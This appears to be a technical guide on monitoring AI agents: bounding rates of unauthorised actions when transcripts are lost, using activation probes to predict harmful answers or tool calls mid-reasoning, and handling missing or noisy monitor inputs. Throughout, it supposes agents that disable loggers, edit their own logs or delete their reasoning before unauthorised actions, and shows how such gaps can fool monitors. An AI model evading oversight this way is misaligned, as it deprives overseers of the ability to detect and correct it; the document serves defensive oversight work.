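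### Bounds on what the missing runs contain

All of these methods can deal with unread runs because the overseer chose at random which ones to read, but they can't deal with lost records in the same way, because those aren't chosen at random. Suppose that 5% of the runs, or 50,000 a month, leave no usable record, and that 0.1% of the recorded runs are bad. The recorded runs then contain 950 bad ones. The lost runs could contain anywhere from none to 50,000 bad ones, so the total is between 950 and 50,950, or 0.095% to 5.095% of all runs.

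If λ is the share of runs lost and r is the rate among the rest, the general form is

(1 − λ)r ≤ θ ≤ (1 − λ)r + λ

This approach is called partial identification, and the economist Charles Manski did much to develop it from the late 1980s. Unlike a confidence interval, which shrinks as the overseer reviews more runs, this range would remain even if people read every surviving transcript. If the overseer has only estimated the recorded rate, sampling error widens the range further. With a standard error of 0.0375 percentage points, it becomes about 0.02% to 5.2%.

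The width of the bounds depends on how many runs are missing, not why. In the first section's example of agents that disable the logger, only 500 of the million runs were missing, and 0.05% of the recorded ones were bad. The bounds are therefore 0.05% and 0.10%, and the true rate is at the upper end. A server crash that destroys a random 10% of transcripts does not bias the ordinary estimate, but it widens the bounds to between 0.09% and 10.09%. An overseer who knows how many runs are missing can therefore still keep the bounds narrow when agents deliberately delete a small share of them.

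Extra information can narrow the range. If billing and permission records show that 40,000 of the 50,000 lost runs had no access to anything restricted, those runs can't have been bad, and the upper bound falls to 1.095%.

Differences between logging systems can also narrow the bounds. Suppose the company assigns runs at random to two storage servers. One loses 1% of its transcripts and the other loses 21%. If 0.1% of the first server's surviving runs are bad, then between 0.099% and 1.099% of all its runs are bad. Because the assignment was random, these bounds also apply to the whole deployment, apart from sampling error.

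### How bad the lost runs would have to be

Even a range of 0.1% to 1.1% may be too wide for a decision. A sensitivity analysis, which has nothing to do with a monitor's sensitivity, asks how different the lost runs would have to be from the recorded ones to change the conclusion. If lost runs are δ times as likely to be bad as recorded ones, the overall rate is

θ = r(1 − λ + λδ)

With 5% of runs lost and a recorded rate of 0.1%, this gives:

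| δ | Bad runs among the 50,000 lost | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.095% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.100% |
| 5 | 250 | 0.120% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.145% |
| 21 | 1,050 | 0.200% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.595% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 5.095% |

Suppose the company will withdraw the agent if 0.2% of its runs are bad. The overall rate would reach that level only if the lost runs were 21 times as likely to be bad as the recorded ones.

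A ratio of 21, meaning that missing runs are 21 times as likely to be bad as recorded ones, is very unlikely if the records were lost in a server crash, but not if agents can edit their own logs. At that ratio, 1,050 of 2,000 bad runs would have lost their records. That is about half, the same as the share of unauthorised actions that disabled the logger in the first section's example, where missing runs were about 2,000 times as likely to be bad as recorded ones. An overseer should therefore not treat 21 as a safe margin just because it is large.

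### Selection models and multiple imputation

A selection model describes how the behaviour affects the chance that a record disappears. With B equal to 1 for a bad run and 0 for a clean one, and L the length of the run, a simple version is

log odds of losing the record = a + bB + cL

If b is zero, the records are missing at random. If b is positive, bad runs are more likely to lose their records than clean runs of the same length. If we ignore run length, setting b to about 3.1 in the example gives the same overall rate as setting δ to 21, so assuming a value of b in a selection model is another way to do a sensitivity analysis. Engineers may find this way easier, because they can discuss how an unauthorised action would disable a logger but have no way to guess the rate among lost runs.

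Many selection models estimate b instead of assuming it, which is riskier. Suppose we fit a model in which monitor scores follow a bell curve, but the recorded scores lack the high end of the curve. The fitted model will imply that runs with high scores lost their records. But the scores may never have followed a bell curve. Molenberghs and colleagues proved that a model in which the records are missing at random would fit the surviving data just as well.

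A variable that affects whether records are lost but is unrelated to the behaviour, such as a randomly assigned storage server, gives a better estimate of b. If the server that loses more transcripts also shows a lower rate of bad runs, bad runs are probably more likely to go missing.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing outcomes several times and compares the results. In the failed-upload example, 0.3% of the 100,000 surviving long transcripts are bad. For each of, say, 20 copies of the data, the software first draws a rate close to 0.3%, to reflect the uncertainty in that figure, and then labels each of the 100,000 lost runs as bad or clean at random using the drawn rate. The lost runs get about 300 bad labels on average, which brings the total to about 1,000 once the overseer adds the 300 recorded long cases and the 400 short ones. The standard error combines two sources of variation:

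total variance = W + (1 + 1/k)V

where W is the average variance within one copy, V is the variance between copies and k is the number of copies. W is zero here, because the overseer has counted every recorded case. V is about 600, so the standard error is about 25.

The random labels matter because if the software instead gave each lost run its most likely label, it would label them all clean, and the total would be 700.

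Standard multiple imputation assumes that the lost runs resemble recorded runs with the same recorded features, and that the software's model of those features is adequate. For a single rate, it gives much the same answer as weighting by length. It is more useful when several fields have gaps, such as when some runs also lack a recorded length. The overseer can also use it for a sensitivity analysis by assuming a higher rate of the behaviour in the filled-in runs. Drawing labels for the lost long runs at 0.6% instead of 0.3% would raise the estimated total to about 1,300.

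The table sets out what each method assumes when 5% of runs are missing and the recorded rate is 0.1%.

| Method | Assumption about the lost runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | None | 0.095% to 5.095% |
| Bounds from randomly assigned servers | Both servers received similar runs | 0.099% to 1.099% |
| Sensitivity analysis | They are between 1 and 21 times as likely to be bad | 0.1% to 0.2% |
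| Selection model that estimates b | The model's mathematical form is correct, or some variable affects only the loss of records | One estimate, which depends on the model |
| Multiple imputation | They resemble recorded runs with the same features | About 0.1%, if the features are similar too |

An overseer should probably report the worst-case bounds and the sensitivity analysis alongside any single estimate, because results narrower than those bounds depend on assumptions that the overseer can't test with the surviving records.

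Recovering some of the lost runs would be better than any of these methods. Suppose engineers pick 300 of the 50,000 lost runs at random, rebuild all of them from backups and customers' logs, and find no bad ones. The rate of bad runs among the lost runs is then below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and the upper limit on the overall rate falls from 5.095% to about 0.145%. The engineers have to rebuild nearly all of the runs they pick, because the ones they can't rebuild may be the ones an agent tried hardest to erase.

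## Predicting an outcome before the run has finished

To stop an unauthorised action, an overseer has to predict it while the run is still in progress, using the chain of thought so far or the activations behind it. Researchers have used this kind of partial record to try to predict a model's final answer, and also whether that answer will be correct or harmful. A method that works for one of these may fail for another. For example, a method might predict that an answer will be wrong without being able to predict the answer itself.

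### Harmful answers

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three came from the s1.1 series, and two were small distilled models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Learning to reason had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they refused some and complied with others.

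The researchers gave the models harmful requests from three standard collections. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from there, and an automatic judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. A chain of 33 sentences gave 33 labelled examples. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each sentence, and the methods it was compared with used the text instead. The table gives the scores for s1.1-7B with complete chains of up to 500 tokens.

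| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the base rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| The collection's own harmfulness classifier | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The scores are F1 on the safe answers, out of 100. With P for the share of "safe" verdicts that are right and R for the share of safe answers that the monitor finds,

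F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Seven graduate students did no better than the text monitors. On a sample of 60 cases, those who had studied labelled examples had an average score of 52, and those who hadn't had an average of 57. Their accuracy was 76% and 78% respectively, but labelling every answer unsafe could achieve 75%, because up to three quarters of the answers in these datasets were unsafe. The text often misled the students, because it might include a statement that a request was illegal even when the model went on to fulfil it.

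The probe's lead is less consistent across all thresholds than it is on F1. On the two distilled models, the probe had the best F1, but a harmfulness classifier scored higher across all thresholds, by 61 to 54 on one model and very slightly on the other. Some of the probe's F1 advantage on these models may come from a better choice of threshold.

F1 also doesn't show the error rates an overseer needs. If P and R were both 69% on StrongReject, the probe would flag about 89% of the unsafe answers and 31% of the safe ones. A 31% false positive rate would produce about 310,000 false alarms a month in the invented deployment. But every request in the experiment was harmful, and ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false alarms.

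Chan and colleagues used probes trained on the earlier task to predict the final answer from the first part of each chain. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose in a roughly straight line from 50 with no reasoning seen to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They concluded that reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. That threshold is a judgement about how much accuracy is enough, because F1 rose steadily through the halfway point, where it would be about 63 to 65. For the distilled models, F1 levelled off instead of rising steadily.

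The probe's starting value of 50 is well above the 27 expected from guessing, so about half of its eventual advantage was available from the request alone.

### Predictions made before any reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve maths problems, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that guessing would score 50%. Just before the first word of each solution, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right. Its accuracy ranged from 60% to 76%, depending on the model and the problems. For Llama, giving the probe the whole solution raised its accuracy from 60% to 69% on one collection of problems but barely changed it on the other two.

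The wording of the question contains much of the information needed to predict the outcome. On Llama's olympiad problems, a classifier that read only the question reached 69%, compared with 76% for the probe.

A correct prediction of success does not mean that the model has already reached its answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through each of its solutions to 100 olympiad problems and asked for an answer. Only 28 of the replies matched the answer it gave when allowed to finish. Even after 99% of the solution, only 57 matched, so the interruption itself probably interfered with the model's answers.

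A model's choice between actions may form before its reasoning begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

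The prompt could also explain some of this, since it shows whether any available tool suits the request. A second experiment gives better evidence that the activations influence the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average difference between the activations of runs with and without a tool call and added it to the activations in runs that would not have called one. At the strongest setting, 21% to 79% of those runs then called a tool. Adding an unrelated difference of similar size never changed the decision.

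The written reasoning often justified the altered choice. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. The unaltered model wrote that it couldn't play music, while the altered model wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the right response.

### When an answer stops changing

A more direct way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to interrupt it after every sentence, force it to answer, and compare its answers. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for four kinds of task in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. The table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same throughout, starting from the answer given with no reasoning.

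| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 56% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 75% |
| Numerical problems | 19% | 10% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions. That average combines very different tasks and appears to leave out changes that lasted a sentence or two.

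Difficulty also affects how early an outcome can be predicted. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, would choose. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes were accurate from the start. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 had at least 90% confidence in its answer from the first step to the last. A monitor that read the text named the answer only much later, partly because it was allowed to reply that the text didn't yet show one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved gradually.

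Linear probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance at this task, while the successful probes used attention to combine the activations of all the tokens so far. An overseer who tried only linear probes on single tokens might wrongly conclude that the activations didn't yet contain the answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the model's confidence in the answer it was forced to give jumped the most. This "commitment boundary" came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. These figures leave out the earliest decisions, because the researchers dropped every problem the model could solve without reasoning.

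They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they changed a fifth of the numbers before it and removed the later reasoning.

### Why the studies disagree

By contrast, Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, probed open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters as they wrote and found that they committed to an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

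Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Garcia worked mainly with arithmetic word problems and other maths, where the answer depends on several calculations, whereas choosing a tool or recalling a fact does not require them. Datta and colleagues' results on numerical problems were similar to Garcia's, with the forced answer changing at least once on 81% to 90% of the problems.

How early an answer can be predicted also depends on the model, since a large model can often recall an answer that a small one has to work out. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer to recall questions earlier in larger models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

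The choice of measure matters most when people compare headline results. A probe for correctness can beat chance by detecting that a question is hard, even if the model has no answer yet. A forced answer can also seem settled because it is already in the text. Garcia found that when worked solutions ended with a line stating the answer, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Removing that line reduced the drop to 4 points. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, models with 7 billion parameters almost always got the question wrong.

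Copying can therefore make a forced answer look stable late in a run, but it can't explain stable answers from before the reasoning began. Copying had also almost disappeared in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The results on tool choice are probably the most relevant to someone overseeing agents, but they concern a single decision. Scalena and colleagues warn that an agent on a long task may have no single answer to commit to. It might decide to open a password file only after an ordinary attempt fails, and its early activations might not reveal that.

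### Difficult tasks

A probe can seem to predict how a run will go when it only recognises that the task is hard. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) gives enough detail to measure this effect. David sampled 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 across all the problems, but 0.77 within the easy set and 0.72 within the hard set.

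With these success rates, 59% of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a right answer to an easy problem and a wrong answer to a hard one. A rule based only on whether a problem is easy or hard would rank all of those pairs correctly and reach an overall AUROC of 0.77. The next table shows how this AUROC depends on the sample if the success rates stay the same.

| Sample | Right answers that come from easy problems | Wrong answers that come from easy problems | AUROC from difficulty alone |
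|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy problems | 96% | 66% | 0.65 |
| Equal numbers of easy and hard problems | 73% | 18% | 0.77 |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each difficulty, half of them from easy problems | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Balancing easy and hard problems thus makes the distortion larger than in a mostly easy sample. Balancing right and wrong answers within each difficulty level removes the distortion, as does reporting each level separately, which David also did. His separate results suggest that the probe detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard, although problems within a level still vary in difficulty.

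A stricter test would run the same task many times and check whether the probe can tell the good runs from the bad ones. A probe applied before the first token must fail this test, because every run of the same prompt starts with the same activations, apart from rounding differences. It can still identify risky tasks, which is useful for deciding which tasks to examine.

### Run length and the runs that remain

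Only long runs reach the later checkpoints. In David's experiment, 1,500 runs reached the fourth token and 566 reached the 512th, and the remaining runs were mostly on hard problems and ended in wrong answers. The probe's overall score fell, but its accuracy within each level of difficulty hardly changed, which suggests that the score fell because the mix of runs changed, not because the signal weakened.

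In the invented deployment, the same effect would make a monitor look better over time without improving. If it has the same error rates at every checkpoint as the first section's monitor (90% sensitivity and 1% false positives), about 8% of its flags are correct at the start. Once all the short runs have finished, 0.3% of the remaining runs are bad, and 21% of its flags are correct.

An overseer can compare predictions across checkpoints by using the same set of runs at each one. The simplest way is to include only runs long enough to reach every checkpoint, but then the results don't cover short runs. Keeping every run in the comparison, and using its last score after it finishes, is closer to the overseer's situation in practice.

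Length can also affect the labels. David stopped every run at 512 tokens. If he counted unfinished answers as wrong, the probe could have scored well by predicting which runs would be long. A baseline that used length and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached only 0.59, but it used the length so far, which should be practically the same for every run at a given checkpoint. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that the probe was predicting final length.

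A graph plotted against the fraction of reasoning seen is hard to use during a run, because nobody normally knows how much reasoning remains. Chan and colleagues knew when the model was halfway because they set the number of reasoning tokens in advance. An overseer of agents usually has to set checkpoints by the number of steps or tokens so far.

### Choosing when to intervene

The overseer can use past runs with known outcomes to choose a checkpoint, but needs to know when the unauthorised action happened in each bad run. If a monitor flags a run after the action, it has detected the action rather than predicted it, so the test at each checkpoint should exclude bad runs in which the action has already happened.

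The overseer then sets the monitor's threshold to flag 1% of clean runs and plots the monitor's sensitivity against the fraction of the run seen. In this invented example, the company stops every flagged run, and each checkpoint produces 9,990 false alarms a month.

| Share of the run seen | Unauthorised actions still to come | Sensitivity for those runs | Actions prevented | False alarms per action prevented |
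|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 20% | 190 | 53 |
| 25% | 850 | 35% | 298 | 34 |
| 50% | 600 | 60% | 360 | 28 |
| 75% | 300 | 75% | 225 | 44 |

If the overseer can check only once, the best time is halfway through the run, even though the monitor is more accurate later. If stopping a clean run wastes $5 of work, stopping flagged runs at the halfway point is worthwhile only if an unauthorised action does more than about $139 of damage. Stopping a clean run later wastes more work, which is another reason not to wait.

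Checking more than once prevents more actions but gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If its mistakes were independent, four checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 3.9% of clean runs. Checking after each of 50 steps would flag 39.5%, or almost 400,000 runs a month. The true figure would be lower because real mistakes are correlated, as they are in repeated readings of one transcript.

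The simplest solution is to find each clean run's highest score across all checks in the threshold-setting data, and set the threshold so that only 1% of these scores exceed it. About 1% of clean runs will then raise a false alarm at any point, however strongly the mistakes at different checks are related. Using this stricter threshold, the overseer should then measure how many bad runs the monitor flags before the action.

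Another option is to act only after several alerts in a row. Scalena and colleagues tested this with probes that stopped a model's reasoning once its answer seemed settled. On one set of maths problems, stopping at the first signal kept 89% of the model's full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. A delay of five sentences is harmless when the aim is to save computing time, but it may be too long when monitoring an agent, which can open a password file in a single step.

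The overseer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal early in a run might justify using a slower, more careful monitor, and a stronger one might justify making the agent wait for a person to approve its next tool call. Ending the run can require even stronger evidence, since a mistake at that step does the most harm.

If the company stops every flagged run, it also never learns which ones would have finished without an unauthorised action, so it can no longer measure its false alarms. It could let a small random share of flagged runs continue in an isolated copy of the system, where an unauthorised action would do no damage, and use their outcomes to keep the table up to date.

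## Keeping a monitor reliable when some of its inputs are missing

A monitor in use often has to score a run with part of its input missing. An upload may have failed, the provider may have returned an empty field instead of the reasoning, or the software may not have saved the activations. The signal-removal test described earlier retrains the monitor each time it removes a signal, but an overseer can't retrain the monitor for every run with missing input.

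### Filling gaps to predict

Most monitors require a value for every input, so the overseer has to fill in the missing ones, which statisticians call imputation. Which values work well depends on the purpose. When the overseer estimates a rate, the filled-in values are counted in the estimate, so giving every lost run its most likely label in the failed-upload example lowered the estimated total from 1,000 to 700. A monitor, by contrast, only has to predict as well as possible from the remaining inputs.

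A monitor can work with missing inputs even when a crude value fills the gaps. If the software writes −99 for each missing score, an average of the scores will be meaningless, but a monitor trained on data filled this way can learn that −99 means "no score" and rely on the other inputs. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse et al., 2019) proved that filling gaps with a constant before training leads to the best possible predictions, given unlimited data and a learning method flexible enough to fit any relationship. The proof assumes that the chance of a gap depends only on inputs that are never missing. The constant also has to be the same in training and in use, or what the monitor learned about gaps won't apply.

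In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) dropped the restriction on why values go missing. They proved that almost any way of filling gaps works in the limit of unlimited training data, even if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. With three inputs, each complete run is a point in three-dimensional space. Once the gaps are filled, runs missing the same single input all land on one surface, with a different surface for each input. Two such surfaces normally meet only along a line, so a flexible learner can nearly always identify which input was missing and learn the right prediction for that case.

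Both theorems assume a known outcome for every training run, including those with gaps, so the monitor can learn directly how often runs with a particular gap turn out to be bad. They therefore don't contradict the earlier result that the reason some records are missing can't be determined from the surviving records. An overseer who has no outcome labels for runs with gaps can't rely on either theorem.

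Neither theorem gives the amount of data needed, and in practice it matters how the gaps are filled. Conditional imputation fills each gap with the value expected from the other inputs. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that the best prediction rule for data filled this way usually has sudden jumps, which are hard to learn. In their simulations, with 50 inputs, half of the values deleted and 100,000 training examples, the jumps mattered little, and a neural network given the exact expected values came close to the best possible score. Nobody knows those values outside a simulation, and the best practical method was a network that learned to fill the gaps and predict the outcome together.

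### A monitor with two scores

Many monitors are trained only on complete runs, and filling gaps in their inputs with averages can then bias their predictions. Josse and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is the square of an input spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the input is missing, filling in its average of 1/2 gives a prediction of 1/4, but the average outcome is 1/3.

The error can be much larger for a monitor with a threshold. Suppose a monitor adds two scores, one from the agent's actions and one from its chain of thought. Each score follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 0 in ordinary runs and on 2 in bad ones, and the two scores are independent within each group of runs. The overseer flags runs with a total above 3.29, which includes 1% of ordinary runs and 69% of bad ones.

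The table shows what happens to runs that lose one of the two scores.

| Treatment of the missing score | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None missing | 1% | 69% |
| Filled with 0, same threshold | 0.05% | 10% |
| Filled with the value expected from the other score, same threshold | 0.08% | 12% |
| Filled with 1, same threshold | 1.1% | 39% |
| Remaining score used alone, threshold reset to 2.33 | 1% | 37% |

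Filling a missing score with 0 adds false evidence that the run is clean, because a score of 0 is about seven times as likely in an ordinary run as in a bad one. This happens even though 0 is almost exactly the average score, since 99.9% of runs are ordinary. Conditional imputation hardly helps, because the expected value is also close to 0 unless the other score is very high. Filling the gap with 1 adds no evidence either way, because a score of 1 is equally likely in both groups, but few real monitors have such a value.

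Resetting the threshold for each pattern of gaps is more generally useful. Another option is to use multiple imputation to fill in the missing score and average the monitor's output probabilities over the filled-in copies. Josse and colleagues proved this method correct when gaps depend only on fully recorded inputs. In this example, the overseer would flag runs with an average above 1.3%, the probability at the original threshold, and would get the same result as filling the missing score with 1.

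None of these methods restores the lost information, so sensitivity can't return to 69%, but they are still worth using. If a fifth of the runs in the invented deployment lost one score at random, replacing the missing scores with 0 would leave 427 of the 1,000 bad runs unflagged each month. Resetting the threshold would reduce that to 372. If both scores are missing, no threshold can help, so the overseer should send a random sample of those runs to human reviewers.

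### Indicators, separate models and dropped inputs

A missingness indicator is an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. It is most useful when the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome. In another example from Josse and colleagues, the outcome equals the input when the input is recorded and three times the input when it isn't. A model trained on complete cases predicts 1/2 for a missing input, but the correct prediction is 3/2. Adding an indicator fixes this error, but filling the gap with realistic values cannot. Le Morvan and colleagues also found that indicators markedly improved predictions when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself.

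A few indicators do little harm when gaps are uninformative. Van Ness and Halpin-Gregorio (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, proved that useless indicators don't hurt linear models in the limit of unlimited data. With many inputs and limited data, however, they can cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training set. Their solution is to add indicators only for inputs whose gaps are informative. For categorical inputs, such as the type of task, *Imputation for prediction* (2024) notes that a simpler approach, treating "missing" as one more category, is often the most effective.

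The overseer could instead train a separate model for each pattern of gaps. Two inputs have four possible patterns: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither (*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, 2025). With d inputs there are 2ᵈ. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), if each model has the right form, separate models give the best predictions whatever causes the gaps.

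It is hard to find enough data for each pattern of missing inputs. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), a medical study, had 16 patterns, each with between 1 and 243 patients. An overseer with 400 labelled bad runs would have only about eight for a pattern that affects 2% of them. If a monitor caught four of the eight, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

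One remedy is to train each model on every run that has at least the inputs it needs. The model for actions alone would then also learn from complete runs, ignoring their chains of thought. According to *Missing Data and Prediction* (2017), this is appropriate only for some causes of missing data. If agents tend to delete their reasoning before an unauthorised action, training on complete runs will make the model underestimate the risk of runs without reasoning. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the models for different patterns of missing inputs share what they have in common.

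Training a single model with inputs dropped at random achieves a similar kind of sharing. The software hides a different selection of inputs each time it shows the model an example, so the model trains on every pattern, including rare ones. However, the random selection may not resemble the way inputs go missing in practice. *Marformer* (2026) describes a transformer trained by hiding each value with a probability of 15%. When the real gaps depended on other recorded values, this procedure produced biased training examples. The comparison with other methods changed little, but every method made larger errors in one of the two sets of tests.

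### Scores that are present but noisy

A noisy score can harm a monitor's reliability as much as a missing one, and the overseer has no blank entry to notice. For example, if a provider replaced the full reasoning with a summary, the chain-of-thought score would vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Suppose this adds random error with variance 2 to one of the invented monitor's scores, raising the variance of the total from 2 to 4. At the old threshold, sensitivity falls only from 69% to 64%, but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, which increases false alarms from about 10,000 a month to about 50,000. If the overseer raises the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 1%, sensitivity drops to 37%. The clean score alone achieves the same sensitivity at that false positive rate, so a monitor that simply adds the two scores gains nothing from the noisy one.

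The overseer can recover some of the loss by giving the noisy score less weight. The best weight for each score here is inversely proportional to its variance, so the noisy score should count a third as much as the clean one. Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate then rises to 49%.

Noise also ruins calibration. If the monitor converts totals into probabilities with its old formula, it gives a run with a total of 6 a 75% probability of being bad, although only about 5% of such runs are. For very low totals, the probability it gives is too low. An overseer who sees only the scores can't tell which runs need the new weights and formula, so the log should record where each input came from, including which model wrote any summary.

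### When the pattern of gaps changes

A monitor can also fail because the logging changed while the agents did not. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, describe a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Between 76% and 90% of adults in the region had received a vaccine, many of them probably somewhere that didn't report to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump with no change in anyone's health. Zhou and colleagues use the term "missingness shift" for cases where the inputs and outcomes stay the same but the process that causes gaps differs between training and use.

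A monitor can be given missingness indicators, which mark the inputs that are absent. The best predictor that uses them provably stays the same when the pattern of gaps changes, as long as the gaps occur by pure chance or depend only on inputs that are never missing. Indicators therefore protect a monitor in those cases, but they can make it less reliable if gaps in the training data were related to the behaviour for some other reason.

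Suppose that in training, the invented monitor's chain-of-thought score was missing in 20% of bad runs and 5% of ordinary ones, the same rates as for missing log entries in the section on hidden states. A monitor with an indicator for missing scores would learn to multiply the odds of a bad run by 4 when the score is missing and to lower them slightly when it is present. If the overseer sets the threshold for flagging at a probability of 1.3%, the monitor flags 5.5% of the ordinary runs with missing scores. This is reasonable while such runs are uncommon. Suppose a storage fault then raises the share of runs with missing scores to 30%, among both ordinary and bad runs. False alarms rise from about 10,800 a month to 22,500, while sensitivity stays at about 67%.

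The reverse case is more dangerous. Models sometimes skip reasoning on simple requests, so in another training set the chain of thought might be missing from 20% of ordinary runs and only 5% of bad ones. The monitor would learn to treat missing reasoning as a sign that a run is ordinary. If agents later began deleting their reasoning before unauthorised actions, the monitor would catch only 16% of those runs, compared with 39% for a monitor that ignored the gap. Separate indicators for skipped, hidden and lost reasoning would help if the log distinguishes them.

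Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* uses simulated data to show that a model with an indicator for missing values performs well only if the reasons for gaps are the same in development and in use. Publishing the model can change those reasons, because doctors who know that it uses cholesterol may start measuring cholesterol more often. The review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* warns of a similar problem when a model is moved to a hospital with different measurement rules.

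Training the monitor with inputs dropped at random can limit the danger, because the monitor then learns nothing from the gap itself. The overseer can account for the gap separately, for example by multiplying the monitor's odds by 4 when a gap is suspicious and leaving them unchanged during a known storage fault. This multiplier can be changed quickly, without the new labelled runs that retraining would require.

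The worst results occur when there is no indicator and the log stores a missing value as an ordinary zero. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for building examples in which a predictor does arbitrarily badly. In one such case, x₁ is random with variance 1, and

x₂ = −10x₁ + noise

outcome = 10x₁ + x₂ + noise

where each noise term has variance 1. A model trained on complete data will predict 10x₁ + x₂. The two large terms nearly cancel, so the outcome has a variance of only 2. If the log later records x₁ as 0 every time, the model predicts x₂ alone, and its average squared error is 101. Guessing the average outcome every time would give an error of 2.

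If the log has more gaps in use than in training, Zhou and colleagues suggest deleting training values until the two match, then retraining. The overseer can do this without knowing the true rate of gaps. For example, if a score is nonzero in 90% of training runs and 60% of current ones, deleting a third of the training values at random makes the rates equal. This worked well in simulations. But when a model trained on data from one hospital predicted deaths at another, its AUROC was 0.593 with no correction, 0.555 with this correction, and 0.540 with a formula for linear models. The hospitals probably also differed in their patients and in which tests doctors ordered, and neither correction accounts for those differences.

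### Coverage for each pattern of gaps

Some monitors predict an amount, such as the cost of repairing what an agent did, and the overseer will want a range around each prediction. Conformal prediction can produce one for any predictor. The overseer sets aside some runs with known outcomes, called the calibration set, and measures how far off each prediction was. To get 90% coverage from 99 calibration runs, the overseer takes the 90th smallest error and adds and subtracts it from each new prediction. The range will then contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new runs are of the same kind as those in the calibration set. (Coverage here means the share of ranges that contain the truth, not the share of runs in the record.)

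Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that this coverage guarantee holds for almost any method of filling in missing values, whatever the reason they are missing. But it holds only on average across runs, so coverage can be poor for runs missing particular inputs.

For example, suppose a repair cost is the sum of two recorded inputs and random noise, all three independent and normally distributed with variance 1. When one input is missing, the variance of the prediction error doubles. If a fifth of runs lack an input, a range of 1.79 on either side of the prediction covers 90% of all runs, but it covers 93% of complete runs and only 79% of incomplete ones. To cover 90% of each group, the range would have to be 1.64 for complete runs and 2.33 for incomplete ones.

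Zaffran and colleagues give the calibration runs the same gaps as the new run. If the new run has no chain-of-thought score, the software hides that score in every calibration run, repeats the predictions, and calculates the range from the resulting errors. Some calibration runs also lack inputs that the new run has. One version of the method discards these runs, which can leave too few, and another keeps them, which tends to make the ranges too wide. In simulations with ten inputs and 20% of values missing, both versions reached 90% coverage even for the worst pattern of gaps, while standard methods did not.

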